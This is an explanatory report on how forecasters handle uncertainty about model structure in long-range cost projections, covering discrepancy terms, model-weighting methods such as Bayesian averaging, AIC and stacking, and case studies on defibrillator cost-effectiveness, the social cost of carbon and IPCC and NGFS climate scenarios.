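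This approach needs a formula that contains the candidate structures as special cases, a prior distribution for the new parameter, and preferably data that can narrow that distribution. The data for antidepressants included counts of patients moving between states. In technology forecasting, a formula with both time and cumulative production contains Moore's and Wright's laws as special cases, but past prices are rarely enough to determine how much of the decline in price to attribute to each term. The forecast then depends largely on the prior, just as it would depend on model weights.

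Some structural choices have no intermediate options. Draper found no continuous parameter that would connect the twelve oil scenarios. A modeller can still add a switch that selects one structure at a time, as Cael and colleagues did with their six climate equations. They point out that this is equivalent to fitting each model separately and then combining the results by weight. Like a list of separate models, a switch excludes combinations of structures unless the modeller adds them. The six climate equations, for example, allowed only one extra term at a time.

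Jackson and colleagues note that some people regard a treatment with no effect on a disease as very different from one with a tiny effect. A continuous prior distribution assigns no probability to an effect of exactly zero. Where zero is a serious possibility, the forecaster can give it a separate weight, which combines the larger model with a short list.

### Adding a discrepancy term

Both a list and a larger model cover only the structures that the forecaster has thought of. A structure with a weight of zero keeps that weight whatever the data show. A discrepancy term covers the remaining gap between model and reality without requiring another model:

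Z = f(X) + δ

Z is the true cost or benefit, f(X) is the model's output at the true values of its inputs, and δ is the error that remains because the model's structure is imperfect. The forecaster gives δ a probability distribution and, in each run of the simulation, draws a value of δ along with values of the inputs.

In engineering and physics, earlier observations of the quantity often help to estimate δ. Health economists rarely have such observations, because nobody records the lifetime costs of the same population under two competing policies. Strong and colleagues therefore relied on judgement. Since few people can say how wrong a whole model might be, they divided their model into small steps and asked whether each step would produce the correct output from the correct inputs. They added a discrepancy term wherever it would not.

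Strong and colleagues' model compared prescribing exercise with doing nothing. One step calculated the cost of a disease by multiplying its average annual cost by the average number of years a patient has it. The result would be wrong if, for example, costs rise near the end of life, so they added a term for the possible error. They added none to the step that multiplied a disease risk by the relative risk for people who exercise, because that result is correct by definition. They gave each of the 48 terms a mean of zero and generally a standard deviation of 5% of the quantity it adjusted.

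Adding terms for structural error left the average net benefit at £247 per person but widened its 95% interval from between −£315 and £1,002 to between −£886 and £1,444. The probability that the programme was worth its cost fell from 0.77 to 0.66. By the study's measure, structural errors mattered twice as much as uncertain inputs. Most of the effect of structural errors came from the steps that calculated how many people would develop each combination of diseases. These steps remained the most important when the assumed errors were halved or doubled in various combinations.

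Strong and colleagues then improved that part of the model by letting participation decline each year instead of assuming that a fixed share of people kept exercising. The average net benefit dropped to £71, and the probability that the programme was worth its cost fell to 0.59. The discrepancy terms had correctly identified where the model was weak, but they could not show that its central estimate was too high, because a term with a mean of zero widens the distribution without indicating the direction of the error. The modeller can choose another mean, but Strong and colleagues observe that this amounts to declaring the original model wrong.

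The width of the final interval depends on the size chosen for the errors and on whether they are independent. Strong and colleagues consider the method most useful for finding weak points, and think it can fully measure uncertainty only if the modeller can defend a joint distribution for all the errors. Thom and colleagues add that discrepancy terms do not show which structural assumption is more plausible and are hard to interpret in complex models.

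A single large error term can also imply impossible costs. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example uses only model B and adds a normally distributed error to match the mixture's standard deviation of 38. The error would need a standard deviation of about 37, and the resulting distribution would give negative costs a probability of about 9%. Multiplying the cost by a positive random factor instead of adding an error avoids negative costs, but it still produces one broad peak around B's forecast. That distribution doesn't show that the two rival explanations lead to costs near 25 or 122.

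Forecasters can combine the methods by listing the main rival models and adding an error to each for what they all leave out. Draper did this for the oil price, trying standard deviations of 5% to 30% of each forecast and using 25% for his main illustration. This keeps the known disagreements between models visible and allows for some error in even the best model.

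## Choosing weights for the models

The weights in a mixture can matter as much as the models. In the example with models A, B and C, whose mean costs are 24.7, 51.2 and 122.1, the forecaster gave C a weight of 0.2 and the mixture's mean was 54.8. Halving C's weight and dividing the rest equally between A and B lowers the mean to 46.4. Giving all three models equal weight instead raises it to 66.0.

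Forecasters can derive weights from past data or ask experts for them. They can also weight every model equally or assign no weights.

### Posterior model probabilities

The standard Bayesian method, Bayesian model averaging, weights each model by the probability that it is true:

wₖ = p(y|Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(y|Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

Here p(Mₖ) is the probability that the forecaster gave model k before seeing the data y. The marginal likelihood, p(y|Mₖ), is the probability of the data under model k, averaged over the prior distribution of the model's parameters.

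The method works well if one of the models is true, but otherwise the weights can collapse onto a single wrong model. Suppose two models start with equal probabilities and the log marginal likelihood of one is 3 higher. Its odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, so the weights are 95% and 5%. If the data are 20 annual prices, this difference means only that the better model gave each price a probability about 16% higher on average. Ten times as much similar data would raise the difference to 30 and leave the weaker model with a weight of less than one part in ten trillion. A forecaster could get a similar result by switching from annual to monthly prices, if the models wrongly treat the months as independent.

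Even if both models are wrong, this calculation ends up giving all the weight to the one closer to the truth, and the between-model variance disappears as if the forecaster had picked one model at the start. Bowman, Silk and colleagues (2020) call this "a form of overfitting" in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*. They were combining British forecasts of deaths and hospital use, where no candidate was likely to be the true model.

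The marginal likelihood also depends on prior distributions that may seem harmless. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. Normal priors with scales of 10, 100 and 1,000 are all practically flat over that range, so the choice between them hardly changes the estimate of the parameter. But compared with a scale of 10, a scale of 100 divides the model's probability by roughly 10, and a scale of 1,000 divides it by roughly 100. Steel warns that more data do not remove this sensitivity.

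Even a model probability of 0.99 can be fragile. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, one of which had received that probability. They created 1,000 new data sets by resampling blocks of the original series. In 35% of these, a single version had a probability above 0.99, but five different versions reached that level across the data sets.

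Oelrich and colleagues show mathematically that such overconfidence is most likely when the models differ greatly, when each is flexible in its own way, and when they understate the variation in the data. A short list of rival cost structures easily meets the first condition. Overconfidence is less of a problem for models that largely overlap, such as regressions that differ by a few variables.

That may help explain why some people still use the method despite knowing its weakness. Kaplan, Jude and colleagues (2025), in *On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress*, averaged regressions to project how many 15-year-olds in 53 countries will reach minimum standards in reading and mathematics. They admit that it is hard to justify assuming that the true model is among the candidates. But they cite an earlier comparison on similar data in which Bayesian averaging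 predicted slightly better than stacking, the main alternative.

### Weights from predictive fit

A forecaster who doubts that any model is true can weight the models by how well they should predict new data. The most common formula uses Akaike's information criterion (AIC):

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

wₖ = exp(−AICₖ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−AICⱼ/2)

L is the model's likelihood at its best-fitting parameter values, and p is the number of parameters. Standard software reports both. Extra parameters always improve the fit to past data, and the term 2p corrects for this. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2p with p log n, where n is the number of observations, and approximates the Bayesian probabilities described above.

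The choice between these penalties can decide the result. In the aneurysm study by Jackson and colleagues, n was about 1,000 patients, so BIC added a penalty of 6.9 points for each extra parameter, compared with 2 under AIC. The model in which the type of surgery affected later deaths from the aneurysm had a weight of 0.71 under AIC and 0.18 under BIC. Averaged over all eight models, the probability that the newer method was worth its cost was 0.07 with AIC weights and 0.35 with BIC weights. Jackson and colleagues prefer AIC here because they think death among these patients is too complex for any of the candidate models to be true.

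AIC weights can also concentrate on one model. If one of two models leads by 6 points in AIC, it gets about 95% of the weight, and the lead tends to grow with the amount of data.

### The defibrillator study

Jackson, Sharples and Thompson (2010) tried to correct for this in *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*. They compared implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, with drug treatment. Their data covered 965 British and Canadian patients, followed for 3.7 years on average and 7 at most, but the model had to project costs and benefits over the remaining lifetime of a 63-year-old.

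In the base case, the risk of death rose in steps at ages 60 and 70 and then stayed constant. Three alternatives kept these steps but changed which patient characteristics affected hospital stays and drug side effects. Another three replaced the steps with a quadratic, cubic or quartic curve. The last three used the same curves but also let the effect of treatment vary with age.

The study measured predictive fit with the pseudo-marginal likelihood (PML) and the deviance information criterion (DIC). To calculate the PML, the analyst predicts each observation from a model fitted to all the others and multiplies the resulting probabilities. The DIC resembles AIC but uses the average parameter values and an estimate of how many parameters the data effectively determine.

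Using these scores directly would have given the quartic model over 99% of the weight under PML and 95% under DIC. Jackson and colleagues instead reweighted the observations at random 1,000 times and set each model's weight to the share of trials in which it scored best. This reduced the influence of the few deaths after age 80, which may have accounted for much of the quartic model's lead.

| Model of death risk | PML weight | DIC weight | Cost per year of life in full health | Probability of being worth £20,000 per year |
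|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (base case) | 0 | 0 | £16,800 | 0.67 |
| Steps, with other patient characteristics (3 models) | 0.28 | 0.27 | £16,500–£16,700 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Quadratic or cubic curve (2 models) | 0.01 | 0.01 | £29,500–£33,400 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Quartic curve | 0.66 | 0.47 | £38,000 | 0.06 |
| Curves with a treatment effect that varies with age (3 models) | 0.04 | 0.25 | £23,900–£70,500 | 0.15–0.36 |
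| Average with PML weights | | | £30,000 | 0.23 |
| Average with DIC weights | | | £30,400 | 0.25 |

An agency that used only the base case would probably have approved the device at £20,000 per year of healthy life, and one that used only the best-fitting model would have rejected it. Both averages also point to rejection, though with much less certainty than the best-fitting model.

The averages agree closely partly by coincidence. The average extra cost per patient was £42,600 with PML weights and £35,800 with DIC weights, but the estimated health gain differed in nearly the same proportion, so the ratio hardly changed. The base case's zero weight is also misleading, because its results were almost the same as those of the three variants that shared its steps. It received no weight because only the top-scoring model counted in each trial, and one of the others always scored better.

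### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights for all the models together, so that their mixture would have predicted past observations as well as possible:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ]

Here p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) is the probability that model k gives to observation i after the forecaster has fitted the model to all the other observations. The weights must be zero or more and add up to 1.

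Suppose two models, D and E, have no parameters left to estimate and have each made ten predictions. D gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.4 six times and 0.1 four times. E gave it 0.1 in those six cases and 0.4 in the other four. Multiplying the probabilities puts D ahead by 16 to 1, so Bayesian averaging gives it 94% of the weight. Stacking gives D 67% and E 33%, because E does better in the four cases where D does badly. With 100 predictions in the same proportions, the Bayesian weight of E falls below one in a trillion, while the stacking weights stay the same.

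Yao and colleagues recommend stacking when the true model is not among the candidates. They also tested a random reweighting like the one in the defibrillator study, which did better than Bayesian averaging but worse than stacking. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) applies the same reasoning to statistical models written by a language model, finding no reason to expect the true model to be among them.

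A stacking weight is not the probability that a model is true. If two models make nearly the same predictions, one may get a weight of zero even though it is just as plausible as the other. Stacking needs enough past observations to estimate the weights, and it assumes that models will keep their relative strengths. In the COVID-19 study, one model's forecasts of deaths in south-east England had become the best by 1 May 2020, but the methods that relied on past performance did not weight it heavily until 11 May. Bowman and colleagues found that equal weights could do better when a good new model arrived or an existing one changed substantially.

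### Equal weights

Equal weighting gives each of K models the weight wₖ = 1/K and requires only the list of models. Economists have repeatedly found that forecasts combined this way are as accurate as those combined by more elaborate rules, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, attributes much of the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. If the models' errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances of those errors, as *From Many to One* (2021) explains for climate models. But a forecaster has to estimate the variances. If two models are equally accurate and the forecaster has ten past errors from each, chance alone will make the estimated weights more uneven than 79% and 21% about one time in twenty. Those weights would make the variance of the combined forecast's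 error a third higher than equal weights would. Estimating the weights is therefore worthwhile only if the models differ enough in accuracy to make up for the added error from estimation.

The puzzle doesn't prove that equal weights are best. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of accuracy have trouble distinguishing between two sets of weights applied to the same models, because variability in the models can hide even large differences. In the COVID-19 forecasts, stacking had a small advantage over equal weights. For hospital beds, its average error score was 488, compared with 541 for equal weights. For intensive-care beds, the scores were 190 and 192.

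Equal weighting is weak because its result depends on how the forecaster counts models. Suppose four other institutions publish near-copies of model A. Weighting all seven models equally would lower the mean cost from 66 to 42, although nobody has learned anything new. The forecaster could give each type of model a third of the weight, which would bring the mean back to 66. But A and B both predict falling costs, so another forecaster might treat them as one type, give half the weight to C and get 80.

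### Models that share assumptions

Models often share data, code or assumptions, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If n models are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, the error variance of their average is [1 + (n − 1)r]/n times that of one model. The average is therefore only as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent models:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

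Twenty models with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent ones. Five such models would count as about 1.7, and adding more could never bring the total above 2. A forecaster who treated the twenty as independent would calculate a standard error less than a third of the correct size.

This calculation concerns the accuracy of the average, but near-copies of a model can also shift the whole distribution. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimated the probability that warming would exceed 2°C under a middling emissions path. The estimate was 0.72 with 13 selected climate models and 0.85 with all 24 available models, which included more variants of two models already among the 13.

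One remedy is to keep only models that seem reasonably independent. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) selected models by their structure and shared components. Another is to estimate the overlap from past forecasts. In *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, McAlinn, Aastveit and colleagues (2018) developed a method that tracks how each model's bias and its overlap with the others change over time, and applied it to American economic data. This requires a series of past forecasts and outcomes, but the first error of a thirty-year cost forecast is known only after thirty years.

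### Why past fit says little about year thirty

All the data-based methods give more weight to models that better predict observations like those we already have. Over a long horizon, models may differ mainly in their predictions for conditions that nobody has observed yet.

The two models of the heating bill show how weak the evidence can be, because they barely differed over the past ten years. Suppose the weather moves the actual bill up or down with a standard deviation of £50. If one of the models is true, ten years of bills will typically favour the true model by only about 2 to 1, and the wrong model will fit better more than a quarter of the time. Yet the two models' forecasts for year thirty differ by more than £2,000.

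Strong evidence about the past can also be irrelevant to a long-range projection. A model of monthly energy costs may receive nearly all the weight because it fits the seasonal pattern well, even if its long-term growth rate is a guess. In the defibrillator study, the models disagreed most about mortality at ages that few patients had reached. Jackson and colleagues write that assumptions about future changes in disease, mortality and treatment effects are generally untestable, and they suggest showing how the results change under different assumptions.

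Forecasters can instead test models on longer intervals by comparing thirty-year forecasts made from old data with the prices that followed. But sixty years of prices contain only two separate thirty-year periods, too few to estimate weights for several models.

### Expert judgement

Experts can consider evidence that past costs do not contain, such as a physical limit on efficiency or a planned change in regulation. If expert j gives model k a probability of πⱼₖ, and the forecaster gives that expert a weight of vⱼ, the model's weight is

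wₖ = Σⱼ vⱼ πⱼₖ

In the aneurysm study, one choice was whether to assume that 5% of patients die within 30 days of open surgery, as in the trial, or 8%, as in routine hospital records. Model fit cannot settle this, because the question is which patients better represent those the policy will affect. Jackson and colleagues therefore left this choice out of their average and said that including it would require expert judgement, which they recommend eliciting rigorously. Climate economists have used expert judgement to reweight estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide.

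The forecaster can also use the experts' probabilities as the prior in Bayesian averaging. Suppose there are two models and the experts give one of them a probability of 20%. If its log marginal likelihood is 3 higher than the other model's, its weight rises to 83%. If the difference is 30, the experts' probabilities have practically no effect on the weights.

Expert judgement fails when experts are overconfident or have learned from the same sources. The formula for correlated models also applies to experts, so ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent ones. The forecaster also has to choose the experts and their weights, usually without any record of how well those experts predict costs decades ahead.

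### Equal weights or none

The case for equal weights is strongest when several different structures seem plausible and the data can't separate them. With equal weights, the forecaster avoids estimation errors and cannot adjust the weights to get a preferred answer. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) regards equal expected accuracy as a plausible default when a forecaster is unsure which model will do better. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that weights chosen to be optimal may perform worse than a simple average when every model is wrong and conditions change abruptly. This reason matters more over long periods.

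The argument for giving no weights is that even equal weights express a belief. In the example with A, B and C, three ways of counting the models gave means of 42, 66 and 80. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell that it depends on how the forecaster grouped the models. If nobody can defend the weights, it is more honest to report each model's results separately.

But Jackson and colleagues point out in the aneurysm study that when forecasters leave out the weights, readers weight the results informally, by their own opinion of each scenario. Jackson and colleagues recommend publishing the average alongside the separate results. For long-range costs, equal weights for clearly different structures are a reasonable starting point, provided the forecaster explains the grouping and drops any structure the evidence has ruled out.

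Some decision rules need no weights. A forecaster can also work backwards to find the weight at which the decision would change. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, a budget of 60 covers the expected cost as long as C's weight is below about 26%. The budget holder then only has to judge whether C is more or less likely than that.

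## What collections of climate-cost models show and leave out

Climate economics is a large test of these methods because researchers have published well over a thousand estimates of the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide (CO₂). Governments use such estimates to judge whether a rule that reduces emissions is worth its cost.

### How to compute a social cost of carbon

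Economists usually calculate the figure with an integrated assessment model, which joins a simplified climate to a simplified economy. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the model with a baseline path for population, output and emissions.
2. Run it again with some extra CO₂ in one year, such as 2020.
3. In each run, convert emissions into temperatures, and temperatures into economic losses. The formula for the losses is the damage function.
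4. Subtract the losses in the first run from those in the second, year by year, and divide by the number of extra tons.
5. Discount each year's difference to its present value and add up the results.

In symbols, with ΔDₜ for the extra damage per ton in year t and r for the discount rate:

SCC = Σ ΔDₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Suppose an extra ton does $1 of damage next year and the damage grows by 1% a year forever. At a discount rate of 3%, the total is worth $1/(0.03 − 0.01), or $50, today. At 2% it is worth $100, and at 5% it is worth $25.

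Part of the discount rate is an ethical choice. Many models calculate the rate with the Ramsey formula, r = ρ + ηg, where g is economic growth per person and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, discounts later people's welfare merely because they live later. If g is 1.5% and η is 1, lowering ρ from 1% to zero reduces the discount rate from 2.5% to 1.5%.

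Projected costs also depend on the structure of the damage function. In some models, a hot year lowers output only in that year, while in others, warming slows growth, so the economy stays smaller afterwards. At a discount rate of 3%, losing $1 this year and every later year has a present cost of about $34, compared with $1 for a loss this year alone.

### Combining 1,823 published estimates

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, searched 2,839 abstracts and found 147 studies from 2000 to 2020 with original estimates of this cost. The studies contained 1,823 estimates, 832 of them with a distribution for uncertain parameters. For each estimate, the team recorded 31 features, such as the discount rate and the form of the damage function.

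The estimates were combined using a nested Monte Carlo method. Each of the ten million draws selected a study at random, then one of its estimates, then a value from that estimate's parameter distribution if it had one. Studies had equal weight, so a study with fifty estimates counted no more than a study with one. Other weightings, which allowed for shared authors or used citations as a sign of quality, gave similar results.

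For a ton emitted in 2020, the mean was $132 and the median $39, in 2020 dollars. The mean excludes the highest and lowest 0.1% of values, but is still well above the median because the distribution has a long upper tail. Statistical tests suggested that the distribution has a finite mean but an infinite variance, in which case a few extreme values can noticeably shift the average of even a large sample.

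Moore and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributed to the variance.

| Source of variation | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% |
| Choice of model and treatment of model uncertainty | 24% |
| Lasting damage to economic growth | 13% |
| Representation of the climate and carbon cycle | 7% |
| Damage-function parameters | 6% |
| Limited substitutes for nature and other non-market goods | 5% |
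| Learning about uncertain quantities over time | 5% |
| Uncertainty about population and economic growth | 5% |
| Value of extra consumption as people get richer (η) | 4% |
| Extra weight on losses to poor people | 3% |
| Other features | 2% |

Discounting, η and the damage-function parameters together account for 35% of the explained variation, and most of the rest concerns model structure. These percentages apply to the logarithm of the estimates, so they describe proportional differences, not dollar differences. They exclude differences between studies' average results and variation that the recorded features could not explain.

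A feature that few studies vary can account for little of the variance even if its effect is large. Giving extra weight to poor people's losses more than doubled the estimated cost of carbon on average, but it accounts for only 3% of the variance. That share would probably be higher if more economists had tried this weighting. The breakdown therefore depends on what researchers chose to vary as well as on what drives the cost of carbon.

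### What the authors of the estimates believed

The published distribution partly reflects which questions researchers found interesting and which models were easy to use, so Moore and colleagues did not treat it as the answer. In May 2022 they sent a survey to 176 of the studies' authors and received 68 responses, 48 of them complete.

The authors with complete responses put the average published estimate at $60 and their own best estimate at $142. More than four-fifths of respondents thought the published estimates were too low. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap to model structure and most of the rest to damage functions and discounting. The actual mean of the published estimates was more than twice what they supposed. Some may not have known the papers with the highest estimates, or may have been thinking of the official American value at the time, around $50.

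The survey also asked, for each of nine structural features, whether studies that include it produce better estimates than studies that don't. The team converted the answers into probabilities that a model should include each feature. The average probabilities ranged from 58% to 69%, but the features appeared in only 2% to 23% of the published distribution. For discount rates, the team used an earlier survey in which economists gave a mean of 2.3%, compared with 3.4% in the literature.

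### Reweighting the literature

To bring the published estimates closer to these views, Moore and colleagues used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They grew 500 trees, each on a random resample of the 1,823 estimates. At every branch, the algorithm picked ten features at random and split the estimates by the one that best separated high from low distributions. Moore and colleagues then removed badly shaped trees, which left 403.

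They next drew about 1,800 combinations of model structure and discount rate from the experts' distributions. Each combination follows a path through each tree and ends at a group of published estimates with similar features. Pooling these groups gives a new distribution in which estimates with the experts' preferred features count for more. Its mean is $283, its median is $185, and its 5% to 95% range is $32 to $874.

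A critic could object to several steps in this procedure, including converting the survey answers into probabilities. An economist may believe that the climate has tipping points and still think that existing models represent them badly, and the survey could not distinguish these opinions. Most of the studies add one or two features to a simpler model, so many respondents were in effect judging their own line of work. All 176 authors had written such studies, so this objection remains even though Moore and colleagues found no sign that those who replied differed from those who did not.

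Someone could also accept the experts' view of the climate but reject their 2.3% discount rate, which partly expresses a moral view about future generations. Giving extra weight to poor people's losses also partly expresses a moral view, and 19% of respondents disagreed that it improves the estimate, the highest share for any feature.

The team also set the publication year to a recent one. Average estimates rose from $25 in studies published before 2008 to $168 in those from 2016 onwards. Favouring recent work is right if the rise reflects better science, but it pushes the result too high if the rise reflects a change in what researchers chose to study.

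The method of reweighting is itself a structural choice, and it can change the result greatly. A random forest can only reuse published estimates. When no published study has a given combination of features, it averages over the nearest available studies and misses any interaction between those features. Moore and colleagues also tried a regression, which adds up the separate effect of each feature on the logarithm of the cost. Its mean was $633, more than twice the random forest's, though they consider the regression less able to capture interactions and parameter uncertainty.

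Finally, the result of $283 is twice the $142 that the experts gave. Moore and colleagues suggest that the experts were right about the proportional error in the literature but wrong about the literature's mean. The experts' figures raise that mean from $60 to $142, and the paper's method raises it from $132 to $283, so both roughly double it. A critic could just as well trust the experts' dollar figure and discard the ratio. The evidence that the literature underrepresents features its authors consider important is therefore stronger than the evidence for $283 in particular.

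### Whether structure matters more than parameters

Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*. They compared six well-known models and found that uncertain parameters mattered more than differences in structure.

The researchers varied population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric CO₂). Because some of the models are too slow for thousands of random runs, each team ran its model on a grid of 125 combinations, with five values for each parameter. They then fitted a quadratic formula to each model's results and used the formulas in place of the models for a million random draws. The formulas explained more than 99.5% of the variation in temperature on the grid.

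The comparison of structural and parameter uncertainty used the ratio of the standard deviation of the models' means to the total standard deviation. Squaring this ratio gives the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the models' means.

| Output | Ratio of standard deviations | Between-model share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output in 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Temperature in 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
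| Emissions in 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Climate damage in 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

Parameters account for more of the variance than structure does in every output except the social cost of carbon, the one output Moore and colleagues studied. In both studies, structure accounts for more than half of the variance in that output.

The low shares for the other outputs partly reflect how similar the models were. With every parameter at its central value, all six projected warming of between about 3.75°C and 4.25°C in 2100. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons had led teams to revise their models towards one another. The teams also adjusted productivity so that output per person varied by the same amount in each model, which limited structural differences in output. That variation was wide, since raising annual growth by one standard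 deviation, 1.12 percentage points, makes the economy of 2100 about 2.7 times as large.

The 64% is rough because it comes from only the three models that calculate damage. Their median costs were $18, $15 and $2 a ton in 2005 dollars, and the $2 estimate came from a different damage function. Gillingham and colleagues did not vary the discount rate, nor did they vary the damage function's parameters, because half the models had no such function. Including these would have raised the share due to parameters. But a larger set of models could have included features such as lasting damage to growth, which would have raised the share due to structure.

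Their results also show the problem with using a set of models without varying the parameters in each. For temperature, the standard deviation of the models' means was 0.26°C, compared with a total standard deviation of 0.95°C. A forecaster who considered only the spread between central runs would therefore understate the uncertainty by a factor of almost four. For the social cost of carbon, however, a forecaster who varied the parameters of only one model would miss most of the uncertainty.

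### Why the available models are not a sample

Researchers build the climate-cost models that interest them, that funders pay for and that computers can solve, often starting from an existing model. Climate scientists call the resulting collection an "ensemble of opportunity". A poll of a thousand people can be used to estimate a national average because each person had a known chance of selection from a known population. The existing models were not selected at random, and nobody has a list of all possible models to select from.

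In *Using Integrated Assessment Models to Achieve the Paris Climate Target*, Sognnæs (2019) used model documentation to trace these relationships among the 14 most influential models in the Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The models formed three branches, the largest of which produced about half of the report's scenarios. Two models from that branch, MERGE and WITCH, were also among the six that Gillingham and colleagues compared. A common origin makes correlated errors more likely, though not certain, and so lowers the effective number of independent models.

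Related models can also exclude a whole range of outcomes. The Fifth Assessment's estimates of the cost of reducing emissions were all positive. Other published work includes net negative costs, meaning that the policy leaves the economy better off even before counting avoided climate damage. That can happen if the policy corrects some existing waste of resources in the economy. The IPCC's cost estimates all came from general equilibrium models, which represent the economy as a set of connected markets. Sognnæs found that economists can modify such models to produce negative costs, but that few of those in the report had the necessary mechanisms. Most of the estimates came from comparison projects that examined only factors that raise costs.

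The models' agreement on positive costs is weak evidence that reducing emissions costs money overall, because most of the models could hardly have produced any other result. Reweighting those estimates could not have produced a negative cost either. This does not show that reducing emissions saves money overall.

How the IPCC gathers scenarios adds a further problem. For a special report in 2000, it commissioned forty scenarios to cover a wide range of emissions. Critics saw a conflict of interest in the IPCC both creating and assessing scenarios, so it later switched to open calls. *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026) describes the current process, in which modelling teams submit whatever scenarios they have. The IPCC checks that these cover the main physical and economic indicators and agree with past data, but it does not limit how many come from any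 one model.

Teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios for the Sixth Assessment Report, and nearly 1,700 passed the checks. The submissions came from about two dozen models, some of which contributed far more than others. A team can shift the average by submitting more runs, as with the near-copies of model A in the earlier example. Nappo concludes that the "average scenario" and the range containing the middle half of the scenarios have no probabilistic meaning. A policymaker using the collection needs weights from another source, or a rule such as minimax regret that works without probabilities.

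Although there were many scenarios, about 90% used the same "middle-of-the-road" assumptions about population, income and education. In the middle half of the scenarios, the population in 2100 was close to 9 billion, while the United Nations' median projection in 2019 was nearly 11 billion. The scenarios were probably this similar partly because the collection leaves out model runs that have no solution. Runs that assume regional conflict or heavy fossil fuel use often have no solution that meets a strict temperature target. Leaving them out may make strategies that depend on international cooperation look more reliable than they are.

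Some conclusions hold despite these problems. In every scenario of the Sixth Assessment that limited warming to 1.5°C, emissions peaked by 2025. Nappo regards this as informative because many teams had looked for feasible paths, including some with delayed action, and none found one with a later peak. The inference relies on repeated failure to find a counterexample, so it does not require the scenarios to be a random sample.

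### Revisions to the same model

A collection assembled at one date also leaves out how much its models will later change. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group led by central banks, publishes climate scenarios that banks and regulators use to test whether financial institutions could withstand climate policy or climate damage. It updates them roughly once a year. *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?* (Pui, Werner and colleagues, working paper, July 2026) compares four releases, tracking 254 variables, such as steel production and investment in solar power, across five scenarios and three models.

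They separated the differences into three sources:

- Scenario uncertainty is the spread across policy paths, with the model and release fixed.
- Model uncertainty is the spread across models, with the scenario and release fixed.
- Revision uncertainty is the spread across releases, with the model and scenario fixed.

A new release of a model may change the starting values for 2020, for instance because the historical data have improved. It may also recalibrate the model, which changes the path after 2020. To isolate the effect of recalibration, Pui and colleagues gave every path the same starting value. They measured each source by the distance between the highest and lowest paths.

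| Share of variables for which | 2020–2025 | 2020–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| revised starting values exceed the scenario spread | nearly 80% | 23% |
| revised starting values exceed the model spread | over 40% | 13% |
| recalibration exceeds the scenario spread | 85–90% | about half |
| recalibration exceeds the model spread | about half | about a third |

In one model's path to net zero emissions by 2050, for example, the figure for steel production in 2020 rose from about 1.7 billion tonnes in the earliest of the four releases to nearly 2.0 billion in the third, then fell slightly in the fourth. For 2050, however, the fourth release's figure was more than 20% above the third's, so successive releases were not converging. Emissions and carbon prices changed much less because the scenarios set their targets in those terms.

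The small scenario spread in the first five years is unsurprising, since policies that start from the same place need time to diverge. It is more striking that revisions persist to 2050. The comparison with models is slightly uneven, because the range from lowest to highest tends to grow with the number of values. If all three sources varied equally and followed normal distributions, the expected range would be about 2.1 standard deviations for the four releases, 2.3 for the five scenarios and 1.7 for the three models. This makes revisions look somewhat larger relative to models but smaller relative to scenarios, whose differences they often exceed anyway.

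Pui and colleagues did not test whether any release was accurate, and most of their variables are not costs, but their method is easy to copy. A forecaster who keeps old versions of a cost model can run them on the current question and see how much the answer has changed. A large change suggests that the next revision could also be large, even if all the models in the current set agree.

### Official carbon costs

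Official values have also changed considerably between revisions. In 2021 a working group of American federal agencies issued interim values based on three models from around 2010 and a method that had hardly changed since then. Three-quarters of the working group's distribution lay below $52 a ton, compared with only a tenth of Moore and colleagues' reweighted distribution.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a new analysis in 2023 that used a more realistic representation of the climate, lower discount rates and wider parameter uncertainty. Its median was $157, fairly close to the reweighted median of $185. However, the EPA put the probability of costs above $350 at 17%, compared with 27% in the reweighted distribution, possibly because the EPA included fewer of the structural features that raise the estimate.

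The German Environment Agency's 2020 guidance used one model and gave two values. The main value, equivalent to $223, used a pure rate of time preference of 1%. The value for sensitivity tests, $777, used a rate of zero. Changing this ethical parameter alone raised the result by a factor of 3.5.

In January 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing American Energy* disbanded the federal working group and withdrew its estimates. The order also directed the EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal permitting and regulatory decisions.

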